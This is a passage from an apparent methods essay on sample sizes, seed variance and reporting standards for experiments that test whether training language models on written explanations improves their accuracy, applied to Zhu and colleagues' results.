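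The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detecting the gain. With 980 questions, the arms would disagree on about 196. The explanation arm would be right on about 118 of these and the answer-only arm on about 78, a difference of 40 questions. The standard error of that difference is √196, or 14, so the gain is nearly three standard errors from zero.

With 200 questions, the same rates give 24 wins against 16. That difference is about 1.3 standard errors, so the experiment would detect the gain only about a quarter of the time.

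| Arms disagree on | To detect 2 points | To detect 4 points | To detect 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of questions | 1,960 | 490 | 120 |
| 20% of questions | 3,920 | 980 | 250 |
| 30% of questions | 5,880 | 1,470 | 370 |

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) provides a real example close to the middle row. Two methods disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, and the smallest gain the test could reliably detect was 8.3 points.

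Without pairing, detecting a rise from 52% to 56% would take about 2,430 questions for each arm. Kotawala found that pairing reduced the required number by a median factor of 2.15 on one public leaderboard. He also warns that several common calculators give the sample size for unpaired tests, and that a user who simply adjusts it for the correlation between the models can end up with half the number of questions needed. In his example, this adjustment gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

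Showing that explanations make no difference takes a separate calculation. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses an equivalence test, which requires the whole 90% confidence interval to fall within a chosen margin. With 980 questions and 20% disagreement, that interval extends 2.4 points either way, so even a measured difference of zero would not show that the arms are within two points of each other.

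These figures also assume that the questions are independent. But a model's answers to questions about the same passage, or to ScienceQA questions with the same wording, tend to be right or wrong together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. When the model writes out its reasoning, Miller recommends having it answer each question several times and averaging the results. In his example with 198 questions, increasing the number of responses per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

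The extra leakage in the earlier formula is harder to measure than the clean gain, because it depends on four scores. If the leak changes the result on 20% of questions in each arm, independently, the standard error on 980 questions is about two points. A test of that size could detect the five points of extra leakage in the invented example, but not two points.

Five arms make ten possible pairs, and testing all of them makes a false positive much more likely. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by ten, which raises the number of questions needed from 980 to about 1,650. Naming one main comparison in advance avoids most of this increase.

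### How many training runs

Scores vary between training runs, and testing on more questions does not remove that variation. The random seed sets the order of the training data and the starting values of any newly added parameters. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions. They had spent weeks interpreting score differences between training sets, all of which were smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the best and worst of these runs.

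A statistically significant result can still depend on the training seed. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), adding training data appeared to lower the error rate by one point, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The improvement disappeared when the researchers retrained the model with three other seeds. The interval included uncertainty from the choice of test questions but not from the training run.

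Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of seeds in each arm:

$$m = 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and the two *z* values are again 1.96 and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. With their standard deviation of 4.4 points, a four-point gain would need 19 seeds per arm. With a standard deviation of one point, the formula gives about one, though a researcher still needs several runs to find out what the standard deviation is.

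Their estimate comes from only three runs, one of which went badly, and other tasks vary much less. Camburu and colleagues' runs on e-SNLI had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 12.2 (a standard deviation of 3.5 points) across five seeds on the reading test MultiRC. It also reports that no seed worked best everywhere. Five seeds per arm is a reasonable start, and the spread of their results shows whether more are needed.

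### What a paper should report

The left column lists what readers need to judge a claimed gain from explanations. The right column applies the list to Zhu and colleagues' comparison on 18 datasets.

| What to report | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Model, training questions and target text for each arm | Same model and settings in both arms; 20,000 explained examples per dataset |
| Tuning for each arm | One setting for the main results; a wider search on three datasets |
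| Scores with and without written reasoning | Each model tested only in the format it learned |
| Number of attempts and how they count | Ten responses per question; the most common answer counts |
| Controls for length and content | Blank sequences on three datasets; no swapped explanations |
| Results for each seed | One difference per dataset in the main results |
| Number of questions that only one arm got right, with a confidence interval | Main results give only the change in accuracy |
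| Search for test questions in both the questions and the explanations | A suspicion that the teacher had trained on similar questions; no search described |
| A clean test or deliberate leak | Neither described |

Variation between training runs and leakage are unlikely to explain the largest gains, though part of them may come from writing out the solution during the test. If training runs varied as much as the Greek ones, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about six points, far less than the gains of over 40 points in arithmetic. For leakage alone to produce the 50.9-point gain on GSM8K, the explanations would have had to leak more than half of the test questions, even if every leaked question went from wrong to right.

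The smaller effects are less certain. The loss on QQP, 4.7 points after more tuning, could be due to a bad seed. The gains on the two parts of ARC could come from learning, chance or test material in GPT-3.5's explanations.

Repeating the experiments on those three datasets would take little compute. Zhu and colleagues report that training took about 25 minutes without explanations and 40 minutes with them, on four graphics processors. Training both arms with five seeds on QQP and the two parts of ARC would take about 16 hours. Testing would take longer, since their model took about 40 seconds per question when it wrote explanations.
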